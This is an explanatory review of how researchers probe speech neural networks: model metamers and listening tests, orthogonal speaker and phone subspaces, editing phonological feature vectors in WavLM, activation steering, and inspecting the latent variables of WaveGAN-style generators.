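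The other encoders have no decoder, so nobody knows how much their scores understate what they preserve. ConvNeXt without averaging is probably the most affected. Each of its vectors has 5,376 numbers, and the linear layer in front of the Transformer reduces them to 768, losing anything in the remaining dimensions before decoding begins. The gap between ConvNeXt's 35.2% and EnCodec's 89.4% may therefore partly come from the way the decoder receives its input. Glytsos and McFee say that they offer a standardised comparison and don't claim to recover as much as possible. An attacker who designed a decoder for one encoder might do better.

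The prior matters even more when researchers edit a representation before turning it into sound, because they have no source recording to compare the result with.

### Model metamers

The other method uses no prior. In colour vision, metamers are lights with different physical spectra that look the same because they produce the same response in the eye. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to networks for images and sound. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural one. Any differences between the two inputs therefore show what the layer discards.

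The larger study is by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Making a metamer for a two-second speech clip goes as follows:

1. Run the clip through the network and save all the activations **A** at the chosen layer.
2. Start from faint white noise and compute its activations **A**′ at the same layer.
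3. Compute the mismatch ‖**A** − **A**′‖ / ‖**A**‖, and find out how a small change to each sample of the noise would alter it.
4. Change the samples in the direction that reduces the mismatch, leaving the network's weights alone.
5. Repeat for 24,000 steps, halving the maximum step size every 3,000.

Gradient ascent on a single filter works in a similar way, but it searches for any sound that excites one unit, while a metamer has to match the original sound's activations across a whole layer. In the networks that Feather and colleagues studied, each stage depends only on the one before it. Two sounds that match at stage 5 can therefore differ at stage 4, but they also match at stage 6 and every later stage, so the network assigns both the same word.

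The match is never exact, so Feather and colleagues set conditions for accepting a metamer. They used three measures to compare the network's activations for each of a million random pairs of training clips. On all three, the metamer's activations had to be closer to the original's than those of any random pair were to each other. The network also had to assign the metamer the same word as the original.

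#### The listening tests

The tests used two networks trained to identify the word in the middle of a clip. Both first computed a fixed cochleagram, a spectrogram that imitates the inner ear's frequency analysis, and then applied layers of learned convolutions. Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 clips of newspaper text read aloud, each with a different word in the middle.

Participants listened over the internet and typed the middle word, choosing from 793 answers, so guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. Each person heard a clip only once, either in its natural form or as a metamer from one of the stages, so nobody could recognise a distorted word because they had heard the clear version. The researchers checked for headphones and excluded people who did badly on practice clips or simple control items, which left 20 participants in each of six experiments. These participants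 recognised natural clips about as well as listeners in the 2019 laboratory tests, who got 86% right.

The participants had to name the word, not judge whether two clips sounded the same. Listeners can notice differences in voice or background noise that a network does not need to preserve to recognise words. If the network discarded only what people ignore when they recognise words, its metamers could sound odd, but people would still be able to recognise the words.

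Listeners could recognise metamers from the early stages, and most of these sounded close to the original. Recognition fell steeply at later stages in both networks, and metamers from the late stages sounded like noise, though the networks still identified the words in them. The late stages are therefore insensitive to differences that matter a great deal to listeners, including the difference between a spoken word and noise.

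Image networks gave the same result, including some trained without labels. This makes training on word labels a less likely cause in the sound networks, but Feather and colleagues didn't test any self-supervised speech models. Their two sound networks also had a narrow task, and the layers of a model like Whisper may need to preserve more information.

#### Adversarial training

A tiny change to a sound, chosen to mislead a network, can cause a wrong answer even if no listener would notice the change. In adversarial training, engineers generate such changes throughout training and teach the network to give the right answer despite them. Feather and colleagues tried this with changes to either the waveform or the cochleagram.

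Changes to the waveform made the metamers significantly more recognisable to listeners than those of the ordinary network in four of five cases. Changes to the cochleagram improved recognition more, in both architectures. Random changes of the same size didn't have this effect, so exposure to slightly noisy input doesn't explain the improvement. Many metamers from the late stages were still unrecognisable.

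It isn't clear why adversarial training helps. Across all the sound networks, those that were harder to mislead tended to have clearer metamers (a correlation of 0.63), but mainly because adversarially trained networks did better on both measures. Among the adversarially trained networks alone, there was no obvious relationship between the two.

Feather and colleagues also played each network's metamers to the other networks. Metamers from the late stages of ordinary networks were harder for other networks to identify than metamers from adversarially trained ones. Across 144 combinations of network and stage, the metamers that other networks could identify were largely the ones that people could identify too. Metamers would transfer freely if every network trained on words had to ignore the same things, so much of what a network ignores must be specific to that network. Adversarial training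 seems to reduce this part.

People might have peculiarities of their own, so a sound made to match one person's auditory system could be noise to everyone else. Nobody can check this directly, because making such a sound, or metamer, requires access to the activations. Feather and colleagues argue that a system doesn't need these peculiarities to recognise words or objects, because changes to training and architecture greatly reduced them in networks.

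Networks with more recognisable metamers were no better at predicting brain activity. Feather and colleagues used scans of people listening to 165 natural sounds and found a correlation of −0.06 between metamer recognisability and prediction accuracy across the whole auditory cortex. A network can therefore predict the brain's response to ordinary sounds well and still classify noise as a word.

#### Later work

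If the unrecognisable part of a metamer comes from one network's peculiarities, matching several networks at once should remove it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this on images by switching between networks every few steps while adjusting the picture. Metamers from the late layers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but those matched to four convolutional networks together were recognisable, which supports the explanation. The method failed with four ordinary Transformers, and with four adversarially trained ones it produced natural-looking pictures that scored low on recognition. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks, not people, so the results depend on networks and listeners agreeing as closely as they did in the earlier study.

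Most of the other recent work is also not about sound. *MAME* uses feedback from human observers to guide the search for metamers in vision. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that several networks for graph data are insensitive to very large changes in their input.

### Why the two methods disagree

Suppose a late layer of a word recogniser keeps only which of 793 words was spoken, which takes fewer than ten bits. A generator trained on speech would turn this layer's output into a clear recording of the right word in an invented voice. A metamer of the same layer, found by a search that starts from noise, would probably still sound like noise, because any sound the network assigns to that word matches equally well. The generated recording shows that the word can be recovered from the layer's output, and the metamer shows how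 little else about a sound affects that output.

If an encoder gives the same output for every sound, the generator still produces natural speech, but the metamer is just the starting noise, which already matches the encoder's output for the original sound. If an encoder copies the waveform, both methods return the original sound. Such an encoder would pass the listening test without being able to recognise anything, so Feather and colleagues treat failure as informative and success as nearly uninformative.

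The two methods are closely related, because a generator's output is itself a metamer if running it back through the encoder gives the representation it came from. The generator's prior selects for metamers that sound natural. The set of sounds that match a late layer can contain clear speech as well as noise. The search finds only one of these sounds, and which one depends on the starting point and the step sizes. A single noisy metamer proves that the layer discards something listeners rely on, but it doesn't show how much of the set is noise.

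Adding a prior to the search makes its result more like the generator's output. When Feather and colleagues rewarded smoothness in metamers of an ordinary image network, people recognised the metamers better, but still not as well as those of an adversarially trained network. The researchers left such rewards out of their main experiments to test the network alone. A strong enough prior would make the result look natural whatever the network had learned.

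The search for a metamer can also get stuck, a problem generators don't have. This happens particularly in layers where many units output exactly zero and don't respond to small changes in the sound, and Feather and colleagues had to modify the calculation for such layers. A researcher learns nothing about the layer from a failed search, but anyone can verify a successful match by running both sounds through the network.

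Averaging discards the order of the frames, so a search could in principle match a pooled vector with a clip whose sounds come in the wrong order. Feather and colleagues note that a model based on time-averaged statistics gives unrecognisable speech metamers, despite good evidence that human hearing uses such statistics. People may compute the averages and also keep the detailed sequence. An unrecognisable metamer therefore means that one layer's representation isn't enough to recognise speech as people do, but the same information could still be part of a larger system that can.

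## Editing directions in a representation and resynthesising the speech

If WavLM encodes voicing as a direction, moving the frames of a [p] along that direction and turning them back into sound should produce a [b]. Reconstructing unedited frames shows which properties survive but not how the network arranges them, so it can't test this. An edit also has to leave the speaker and the neighbouring sounds unchanged, which depends on the angles between the directions that encode them and the voicing direction.

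### Speaker and phone at right angles

Two directions are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, so that moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. Suppose one direction encodes the speaker and another the vowel. If they are orthogonal, a step of length 1 along the speaker direction changes only the voice. If they meet at 60 degrees, the same step also shifts the position along the vowel direction by cos 60°, or 0.5. Speakers differ from each other in many ways, and so do phones, so encoding either takes a subspace rather than a single direction. Two subspaces are orthogonal if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other.

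Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, compared speaker and phone directions in CPC and APC, two self-supervised models that predict upcoming frames from past ones. They averaged all the frames of each of 40 speakers and, separately, all the frames of each of 39 phones. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the speaker averages differ most, and did the same for the phone averages. They measured the similarity between directions by absolute cosine, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 for parallel directions. In the larger CPC model, the similarity between each of the 20 main speaker directions and its closest phone direction averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26.

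These numbers are low, but most directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Among 39 random directions, the one closest to a given speaker direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.1. Comparison with an untrained network is more informative. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, found that the two main speaker directions of an untrained CPC line up closely with its two main phone directions. They also removed the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the largest, and measured how much of the variation between phones was left. The trained CPC kept the most, followed by a log-mel spectrogram and then the untrained CPC. Five trained Transformer models, including HuBERT and WavLM, also separated speaker and phone information well. However, an untrained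 HuBERT came fairly close in its last layers, so training may not be responsible for all of the separation.

Orthogonality makes it possible to remove the speaker and keep the phones. For a frame **z** and a speaker direction **v** of length 1, Liu and colleagues computed

**z**′ = **z** − (**z** · **v**)**v**

and repeated this for all 40 speaker directions. In the larger CPC model, the error rate of a speaker probe rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while that of a phone probe barely moved, from 25.2% to 25.4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method removes nearly all speaker information. But guessing among 40 speakers would be wrong 97.5% of the time, so the probe was still right about seven times as often as chance. With 57 directions learned from 251 other people, the error rate reached only 65.5%. Subtracting each utterance's average, a much simpler method, raised it to 69.0%. As Naowarat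 and colleagues later found for HuBERT, a speaker subspace fitted to one group of people doesn't fully cover the voices of others.

Editing can also change speaker information instead of removing it. *LinearVC* (Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) converted one person's voice into another's with a single linear transformation of self-supervised features, and a rotation alone was enough for high-quality results. A projection that kept only 100 dimensions for the spoken content also gave competitive results. The same transformation applies to every frame, so the difference between two voices must be fairly similar across phones, though it may not be identical. *SSL-GMMVC* (2026) argues that one global transformation can't adapt to structure that varies between groups of phones, and replaces it with a set of local ones.

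### Several phones in one frame

Encoding voicing as a direction creates a problem when a frame also carries information about its neighbours. If the frame used the same direction for the current and previous phones, a [b] after [s] and an [s] after [b] would have the same amount of voicing along that direction, so it would not show which phone was voiced.

Separate directions for each position would solve this. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found such directions in the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. They computed several voicing vectors from the middle frame of each phone. The first was the average of frames whose own phone is voiced minus the average of frames whose own phone is voiceless. For the others, they grouped the same frames by the voicing of a neighbouring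 phone, up to two phones before or after. They did the same for seven other properties, such as nasality and lip rounding.

Vectors for different positions were close to orthogonal, but the vectors within each position were related to one another in the same way. For example, "high vowel" pointed away from "low vowel" whether it described the current phone or the next one. The vectors were shorter for phones further from the current one, so a frame encodes its own phone most strongly, then the immediate neighbours, then the phones beyond them.

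The positions follow the phones rather than fixed time intervals. When a voiced phone follows a voiceless one, the frames' similarity to the "next phone is voiced" vector falls at the boundary, while their similarity to the "current phone is voiced" vector rises. On average, the two curves cross at the frame where human annotators marked the boundary. WavLM was trained without phone boundary labels, so it must infer something close to them from the sound.

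In the position study, tests could identify a phone's features from WavLM's frames for neighbouring phones, but from spectrogram frames only near the phone itself. Encoders can therefore carry phonetic detail from one phone's frames to another's. The cues to the missing [t] or [d] in Mojarad and Tang's study may have come from elsewhere in the word rather than from the sound of the [n], although the position study doesn't prove this.

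### Adding and subtracting phones

In *[b] = [d]*, Choi and colleagues tested whether the same voicing vector works for different consonants. [b] and [p] are both made with the lips, [d] and [t] with the tongue behind the upper teeth, and in each pair only the first is voiced. Suppose a representation had just two numbers, one for voicing and one for place:

- [t] = (−1, −1)
- [d] = (1, −1)
- [p] = (−1, 1)
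- [b] = (1, 1)

Subtracting [t] from [d] cancels the place and leaves (2, 0), a voicing vector. Adding it to [p] gives (1, 1), which is [b]. The four phones form a parallelogram, so adding the place vector, [p] − [t], to [d] also gives [b].

Real phones vary from one recording to the next, so [d] − [t] + [p] never exactly equals [b]. Choi and colleagues therefore compared three average cosine similarities. The upper limit was the similarity between two recordings of [b], and the lower limit was the similarity between [b] and a random other phone. They counted an analogy as successful if the similarity between [b] and [d] − [t] + [p] fell between these limits, with no overlap between the 99% confidence intervals.

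They generated the analogies from PanPhon, a database that describes each phone by 21 features, such as voiced, nasal and rounded. This gave 236 sets of four phones for TIMIT and 468 for VoxAngeles, a collection of recorded words in 95 languages other than English. Of the VoxAngeles sets, 68% contained a phone that English lacks. They tested the large versions of three speech models, all trained only on English, and compared them with mel spectrograms and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the overall shape of the spectrum. The table gives success rates at each model's best layer.

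| Representation | English (TIMIT) | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs, computed on the whole utterance | 19% | 19% |
| MFCCs, computed on the phone alone | 67% | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

WavLM's result is impressive because it holds for languages the model was not trained on. The case for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT is weaker. When Choi and colleagues cut each phone out of the recording before computing its MFCCs, the MFCCs' success rate rose above wav2vec 2.0's on both collections and above HuBERT's on the 95 languages. They suspect that the improvement comes from normalising the loudness of each phone separately. The speech models, by contrast, did worse without the surrounding sound.

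The lower limit is also easy to exceed. Suppose voicing moved lip sounds along the second axis instead of the first, putting [b] at (−1, 3). The sum would still be (1, 1), and its similarity to [b] would drop to 0.45. The average similarity between [b] and the other three phones would be −0.15, so the analogy would count as a success even though voicing had no consistent direction. [p] alone would match [b] better than the sum does, with a similarity of 0.89.

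An alternative metric avoids this weakness by testing whether [b] − [p] is more similar to [d] − [t] than to differences between mismatched phones. The speech models again did better than the spectral features, but the best layers were usually in the middle of the network, whereas the success rate for WavLM and HuBERT had peaked at the last layer. The metric could be applied to only 36 of the 236 English sets and 112 of the other 468. Choi and colleagues do not explain the disagreement. It matters because they chose WavLM's last layer for their editing experiment based on the success rate.

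Phonological vectors can also serve as detectors. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, measured how far each WavLM frame extends along each vector and chose the phone whose PanPhon description fits best. The vectors needed less than a minute of labelled English speech. With the correct phone boundaries supplied, the error rate on VoxAngeles was 6.4% for phones that occur in TIMIT and 9.4% for phones that don't, with partial credit for similar phones. A classifier that memorised the phones in its training data could not have recognised the new ones. When neither system received the boundaries, however, a recogniser fully trained on TIMIT made fewer errors than the vector method, with 7.2% against 22.9% on TIMIT and 22.4% against 24.3% on VoxAngeles. These results strengthen the evidence that the features are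 decodable, but they don't show what happens when someone changes them.

### Turning a feature up and down

In their second experiment, Choi and colleagues applied the edit **R** + λ**v** to one phone per utterance, with λ between −5 and 5. They tested voicing and seven other features, computing four of the vectors from vowels only and four from consonants only. At λ = 1, the edit moves the phone's representation by the average difference between phones with and without the feature. At λ = −5, it moves the representation five times as far in the opposite direction.

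For each vector, they edited 3,000 utterances, choosing the phone and the strength λ at random. They measured the sound of the phone before and after the edit and computed the rank correlation between λ and the change. Phoneticians know how each feature affects the sound, so the expected direction of change was fixed beforehand.

| Feature | Example | Measurement | Predicted and observed change as λ rises |
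|---|---|---|---|
| High vowel | "tea" | first formant | falls |
| Low vowel | "ah" | first formant | rises |
| Back vowel | "moo" | second formant | falls |
| Rounded vowel | "moo" | second formant | falls |
| Nasal | [m] | width of the first formant | falls |
| Sonorant | [l], [m] | harmonics relative to noise | rises |
| Strident | [s] | spectral centre of gravity | rises |
| Voiced | [z] | spectral centre of gravity | falls |

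The spectral centre of gravity, also called the spectral centroid, rises with the hiss of an [s] and falls when the vocal folds add energy at low frequencies.

All eight changes went in the direction listed, and the edits gave nearly the same pattern on VoxAngeles. But one of the eight is doubtful. The paper's table of predictions lists a narrower first formant for nasal sounds, whereas according to its appendix, the nasal cavity broadens the formant by spreading out its energy. If the appendix is right, the observed change contradicts the theory. The other seven are not independent tests, because the vectors for high and low vowels point in nearly opposite directions. If one lowers the first formant, the other can be expected to raise it.

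Adding more of the sonorant vector to a sound that was already sonorant changed little, since an [m] can hardly become more sonorant. Choi and colleagues report similar saturation for voiced and non-strident consonants.

Spectrograms of individual phones show more than the single measurements. Subtracting the voicing vector from a [b] made vocal fold vibration start later after the lips opened. Adding it made the vibration start earlier, and at high strengths before the lips opened. The timing of this vibration is better evidence of voicing than the centre of gravity, which would also fall if the consonant merely lost some hiss. Adding the nasal vector to [b] weakened the burst as the lips opened and introduced a low murmur like that of an [m]. Adding the strident vector replaced the burst with noise above 4 kHz.

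Choi and colleagues also added the rounding vector to [i], the vowel of "tea". English has no rounded version of this vowel, although French has one in "tu". The formants fell together, as they do when a speaker rounds the lips, and the researchers conclude that the vector generalises to a vowel that English lacks. But the rounded vowels of English are all back vowels, so the average difference between rounded and unrounded vowels includes some backness. Pulling the tongue back would also lower the second formant. Comparing the edited vowel with recordings of "tu" and of unrounded back vowels would help to distinguish rounding from backness.

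Choi and colleagues also conclude that WavLM encodes the features as continuous scales rather than on-off switches, because the average measurements changed smoothly with λ. The averages alone can't establish this. Each utterance was edited at only one strength, so the curve combines different phones. If every [p] flipped abruptly to [b], but each at its own strength between 0 and 2, the average would still rise smoothly. Each set of spectrograms shows one phone at seven strengths, and the changes are gradual, but there are only a few examples. Anyone can repeat the test on their own recording with the team's *Phonological Vector-based Speech Editing Demo*.

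The list of features came from PanPhon, not from WavLM. Any division of the phones into two groups produces a difference between averages, even a phonetically meaningless one. The experiment therefore shows that eight known features have directions that work, but not that these features describe WavLM best. The vectors also mix features that tend to occur together. All the nasal consonants in the English data are voiced, so a voicing vector averaged over all consonants contains some nasality, and the vectors for voiced, nasal and sonorant do point in similar directions. Using only pairs such as [b] and [p] would avoid this problem, but a vector from a single pair had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the full vector.

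### What the vocoder contributes

Every measurement in the editing experiment also depends on the vocoder's prior, which favours sounds that resemble real speech. If an edit moves a [p] only part of the way towards [b], into a region that no recording occupies, the vocoder might still produce a clean [b]. A listener would then attribute to WavLM a precision that came from the vocoder.

Choi and colleagues added an identical vector to every frame of the consonant, yet in the resynthesised speech the burst disappeared or vocal fold vibration started earlier. They take this as evidence that WavLM encodes the internal timing of the phone. The vocoder could also have supplied the timing, since it had learned from thousands of examples how voiced consonants unfold.

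The edited frames are also inconsistent with the frames around them. According to the position study, the frames of a vowel before a [p] encode that the next phone is voiceless. Editing only the [p] frames leaves that information unchanged, so the vocoder receives conflicting information about whether the consonant is voiced. A more complete edit would also add the "next phone is voiced" vector to the frames before the [p] and the "previous phone is voiced" vector to the frames after it.

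Choi and colleagues ran two checks. With no edit (λ = 0), the vocoder reproduced the original measurements closely, so it doesn't distort unedited speech much. This is only weak evidence of how it handles edited frames. They also trained the same type of vocoder on MFCCs and repeated the edits with MFCC vectors, which had almost no consistent effect. A vocoder therefore doesn't turn just any difference between phone averages into the right sound. This failure is a little puzzling, because MFCCs describe the shape of the spectrum directly, and shifting them ought to shift its centre of gravity. The MFCC vocoder may have handled edited input poorly.

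The English and multilingual experiments used vocoders trained on different speech but with the same design, which the paper lists as a limitation. Repeating the experiments with a second vocoder design would show which effects still appear. The resynthesised speech could also be run back through WavLM to compare the new frames with the edited ones. If they matched, the speech would have the intended representation, but if the new frames were ordinary [b] frames, the vocoder would have undone the edit.

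### Random directions of equal length

Choi and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random directions of the same length. As in amnesic probing, that control would show how much of an effect comes from simply disturbing the representation, and the disturbance is large at λ = 5.

Even without a random-direction control, the results are hard to explain by damage alone, because damage should look similar at −5 and +5, and the measurements moved in opposite directions on the two sides of zero. A random direction could still steadily raise or lower a formant by chance, and the change would have the predicted sign half the time. In WavLM's 1,024 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with the voicing vector by only about 3%, so its effect would probably be small, but it would have to be measured to provide a baseline.

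In *Decodability Is Not Controllability*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited VoxCPM2, a speech generator that imitates the voice in a reference recording. For 60 ordered pairs drawn from 30 speakers, they subtracted speaker A's activations from speaker B's and added the difference at the positions that hold A's reference recording. When they did this at the first of eight layers in one part of the model, the output became more similar to B than to A in all 60 pairs. As controls, they used random directions of equal length and directions orthogonal to the difference, which had this effect in at most one pair.

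The orthogonal edits still lowered the voice's cosine similarity to speaker A by 0.195, but they didn't bring it any closer to speaker B. A researcher who measured only the distance from the original voice would have counted them as a partial success. The comparison therefore distinguishes edits that steer a voice towards a target from edits that only disturb it.

This edit doesn't show that VoxCPM2 has a general direction for speakers. At full strength, adding B − A to A gives B, so the edit amounts to copying B's activations into the reference positions. That is a good test of whether those activations control the voice, but applying one average vector to new recordings would be a stronger test of vector arithmetic.

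At the last of the eight layers, a probe identified the speaker with 97.0% accuracy from the same positions, but the edit failed for all 60 pairs. It failed because the next stage takes only the final position of the sequence as input, so nothing uses the edited activations. Probing can't reveal this, because a probe can be given activations that the rest of the model doesn't use.

An edit can have a larger effect than random directions and still not have the intended one. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) tried to change the emotion in the speech of Moshi, a model that listens and talks at the same time. An emotion classifier gave "neutral" a probability of 0.60 without an edit, between 0.53 and 0.60 with each of four random directions, and 0.04 with the vector for anger. But with the anger vector, it gave "happy" a probability of 0.33 and "angry" only 0.18.

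Kuli traces this to a component shared by the anger, happiness and surprise vectors. The anger vector computed from half of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger vector from the other half and 0.60 with the surprise vector from that other half. Removing half of the shared component raised the probability of "angry" to 0.29, above that of "happy", but worsened the results for surprise. A probe at one of the edited layers could tell the three emotions apart with 68% accuracy, twice the rate of guessing, so the layer contained information that the vectors failed to isolate.

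The vectors for voiced, nasal and sonorant overlap in a similar way. Applying each vector in turn and measuring all the features would show whether the voicing vector also makes a consonant nasal, which tests with random directions wouldn't show. It would also show which measurements are specific enough to tell the features apart.

### From manipulable to used

Choi and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that several phonetic features can be manipulated in WavLM's last layer, with a vocoder turning the edited frames into speech. They don't show that WavLM uses those features, because no later layer receives the edited frames. The edits to VoxCPM2 and Moshi show that the changed activations affect the model's own output, because the rest of the same model processed them and produced the sound. Aparin and colleagues' steering of Whisper with sparse features has the same advantage.

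A similar test in WavLM could use the model's predicted cluster numbers as the output, without a vocoder. In English, a puff of air usually follows the [p] of "pat" but not the [b] of "bat", so the start of the vowel sounds different. A researcher could hide the start of the vowel, add the voicing vector to the frames of the [p] at layer 12, and run the remaining 12 layers. If WavLM uses voicing to predict what comes next, its predictions should shift towards the clusters that normally follow a [b], and random vectors of the same length should not cause this shift.

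## Changing the latent variables of a speech generator

A researcher can study a speech generator by changing one of its latent variables and measuring the resulting sound. The generator produces the sound itself, without the separate vocoder used in the experiments on WavLM, so any change in the sound is a change in the model's own output. It is hard to know which variable to change, because these generators have about a hundred, training doesn't label them, and one property of the sound may depend on many of them at once.

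### Two networks in competition

Donahue, McAuley and Puckette introduced the speech generator WaveGAN in 2019. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which means that two networks train against each other. The generator turns 100 random numbers between −1 and 1 into 16,384 samples, just over a second of sound at 16 kHz. The discriminator takes a sound, either recorded or generated, and gives it a score. Training adjusts the discriminator to score recordings above generated sounds, and adjusts the generator to raise the scores of its own sounds. Both adjustments act on the same quantity:

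V(D, G) = E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

Here x is a recording, z is the generator's random input, D(·) is the discriminator's score and E is an average. If recordings score 4 on average and generated sounds score 1, V is 3. Training updates the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. A penalty limits how steeply the score can change between similar sounds, because otherwise the discriminator could raise V by scaling up all its scores.

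Only the discriminator receives recordings. The generator changes only in response to the discriminator's scores, and it sometimes produces combinations of sounds that are not in any recording.

### A code that a third network has to recover

In *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, Beguš (2020) added a third network, Q, an idea he took from the image generator InfoGAN. Some of the latent variables form a code, and the rest stay random. Q receives only the generated sound, and training adjusts both Q and the generator so that Q can predict the code from it. In ciwGAN, the code selects one of several classes, for example [0, 0, 1, 0, 0]. In fiwGAN, each bit of the code can be 0 or 1, so three bits give eight codes.

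The aim is to raise the mutual information between the code c and the generated sound. With H for uncertainty in bits and a vertical bar for "given", it is

I(c; G(z, c)) = H(c) − H(c | G(z, c))

The last term is hard to compute, because it requires the true probability of every code given a sound. Training uses Q's estimate instead, which gives a quantity that can't exceed the true mutual information:

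L = H(c) + E[log₂ Q(c | G(z, c))] ≤ I(c; G(z, c))

With eight equally likely codes, H(c) is 3 bits. If Q always gives the correct code a probability of one half, L is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, so the sound carries at least 2 bits of information about the code. The complete objective is V − λL, where λ sets the weight of L. The discriminator's updates raise this objective, and the generator's and Q's updates lower it.

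Beguš trained a ciwGAN with five classes on 3,205 recordings of five English words, without word labels. He then generated 100 sounds for each class, and a phonetically trained listener who didn't know the details of the experiment transcribed them. One class produced "rag" 98 times, another "water" 84 times, and two others "suit" and "year" about 70 times each. The fifth produced "water" 61 times and "oily" 26 times. Beguš still assigned it to "oily" because no other class produced that word as often, and further training raised the share of "oily" to 37%.

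The objective does not involve words, so the code could have selected loudness or the speaker's sex instead. Beguš argues that words are the easiest for Q to recover, but he had also cut the recordings into single words and provided exactly as many classes as there were words. In a harder test, he trained a fiwGAN with 13 bits, or 8,192 codes, on all 6,229 different words of the TIMIT corpus. He tried 70 of the codes, and 29 of them each produced mostly one recognisable word.

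A single bit may also stand for part of a word. In a fiwGAN with three bits and eight words, the codes for "ask", "greasy" and "suit" all had the first bit switched on. The fourth code with that bit on produced "dark", and in about 27% of the recordings of "dark" the final [k] ended in a hiss like an [s]. The first bit might therefore encode [s]. This could be a coincidence, because all four codes share the value of some bit in 6 of the 70 possible sets of four (8.6%). Better evidence is that the "dark" code sometimes produced "start" by mistake, although the training data contained neither that word nor the sequence [st].

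### Values far outside the training range

*Generative Adversarial Phonology* (Beguš, 2020) had introduced a way to find out what a single latent variable does. Beguš trained an ordinary WaveGAN, without Q, on 5,463 short pieces of English words. Each piece contained a [p], [t] or [k] followed by a vowel, and 533 of them also had an [s] in front, as in "spit" compared with "pit". The [s] is a useful test case because anyone can hear whether a generated sound contains one.

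Beguš generated sounds from random inputs, labelled each one for the presence of [s], and used regression to find which of the 100 latent variables predicted the label. Seven stood out as predictors. He then set one of them to values far beyond the range used in training. *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms* (Beguš and Zhou, 2021) gives the results for the eleventh variable. At −1, the edge of the training range, [s] became only modestly more common. At −15 it occurred in 87% of the sounds, and at −25 in 96%, compared with 10% of the training data. As the variable increased again in small steps, the hiss grew quieter until the [s] disappeared.

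A simplified calculation shows why such large values are needed. Suppose a unit in the generator's first layer adds up all 100 variables with equal weights. If 99 of them vary randomly between −1 and 1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 5.7. A value of 1 for the last variable hardly affects the total, but a value of 15 usually outweighs the other 99 combined.

The same calculation suggests that sounds made with extreme values should resemble one another, and Beguš found this in the eight-word fiwGAN. When he set the bits to 2, the six words with clear codes appeared about half the time. When he set them to 15, four codes produced their word in 100 of 100 sounds, by his own count, and the sounds for each code were almost identical despite different random inputs. He concludes that extreme values reveal the generator's underlying version of each word.

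Extreme values can also give misleading results. The code for "suit" produced an [s], a vowel and a [t] in 87 of 100 sounds, but the vowel's formants, at 663 and 1,618 Hz, were those of a more central vowel than the one in "suit". Setting both the second and third bits of the code to 15 gave a sound that was hard to identify, probably a blend of "like" and "year". In the fiwGAN trained on all of TIMIT, values far outside the training range made the speech unintelligible. The technique therefore needs checking on each new generator, which is difficult when nobody knows what the output should be.

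### Following a variable through the layers

A latent variable and a waveform are the two ends of the generator. Beguš and Zhou wanted to examine the layers in between, each of which holds many feature maps. A feature map is the output of one learned filter over time. After each layer's activation function (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero, they averaged all the maps at each moment:

a(t) = (1/n) × Σ C_i(t), summed over the layer's n feature maps C_i

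The result is a single curve for each layer. Without the ReLU step, positive and negative values could cancel out. The curve lines up in time with the final waveform, so Beguš and Zhou could analyse it with ordinary phonetics software. The curve is easier to interpret than the filters' frequency responses, which don't show what a layer contains for a particular sound.

Each layer of the generator has four times the time resolution of the one before, so its curve can represent frequencies four times as high. The table shows how closely pitch and intensity in each layer's curve followed those of the final sound. It covers 30 sounds from a ciwGAN trained on made-up words, some of which repeat their first syllable.

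| Layer | Values per second | Highest traceable frequency | Correlation, intensity | Correlation, F0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | 31 Hz | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 250 | 125 Hz | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 Hz | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2,000 Hz | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The generator seems to produce the rise and fall in loudness first and add the faster vibration of the voice later. In the WaveGAN trained on "pit" and "spit" sounds, vowel durations in the fourth layer almost exactly matched those in the output, with an R² of 0.97 over 25 sounds. The results for formants were less clear. In the ciwGAN's fourth layer, the correlation with the output was −0.38 for the first formant and 0.40 for the second.

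The generator computes the whole waveform from the values in layer 1, so those values must determine its pitch, even though the F0 correlations are low in the first two layers. With only 62.5 values per second, layer 1 can't represent the pitch by oscillating at that frequency.

Beguš and Zhou then moved the [s] variable from 5 to −15 in steps of 2 and kept the other 99 fixed. In the first layer, four spikes in the curve grew as the variable fell. In the second and third layers, the spikes became a longer stretch of activity where the [s] would be. By the fourth layer, the curve showed separate periods of hiss, silence and vowel. Because everything else stayed fixed, the variable must have caused these specific changes in every layer. Beguš and Zhou judged the changes from plots. They measured pitch, intensity and duration on randomly generated sounds, but the same measurements would work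 at each step of the variable.

Averaging the fourth-layer feature maps hides a difference between them. When Beguš and Zhou sorted the maps by their activity over 1,000 sounds, one group responded almost only during [s], while the other also responded during the rest of the syllable.

### An experiment on sperm whale codas

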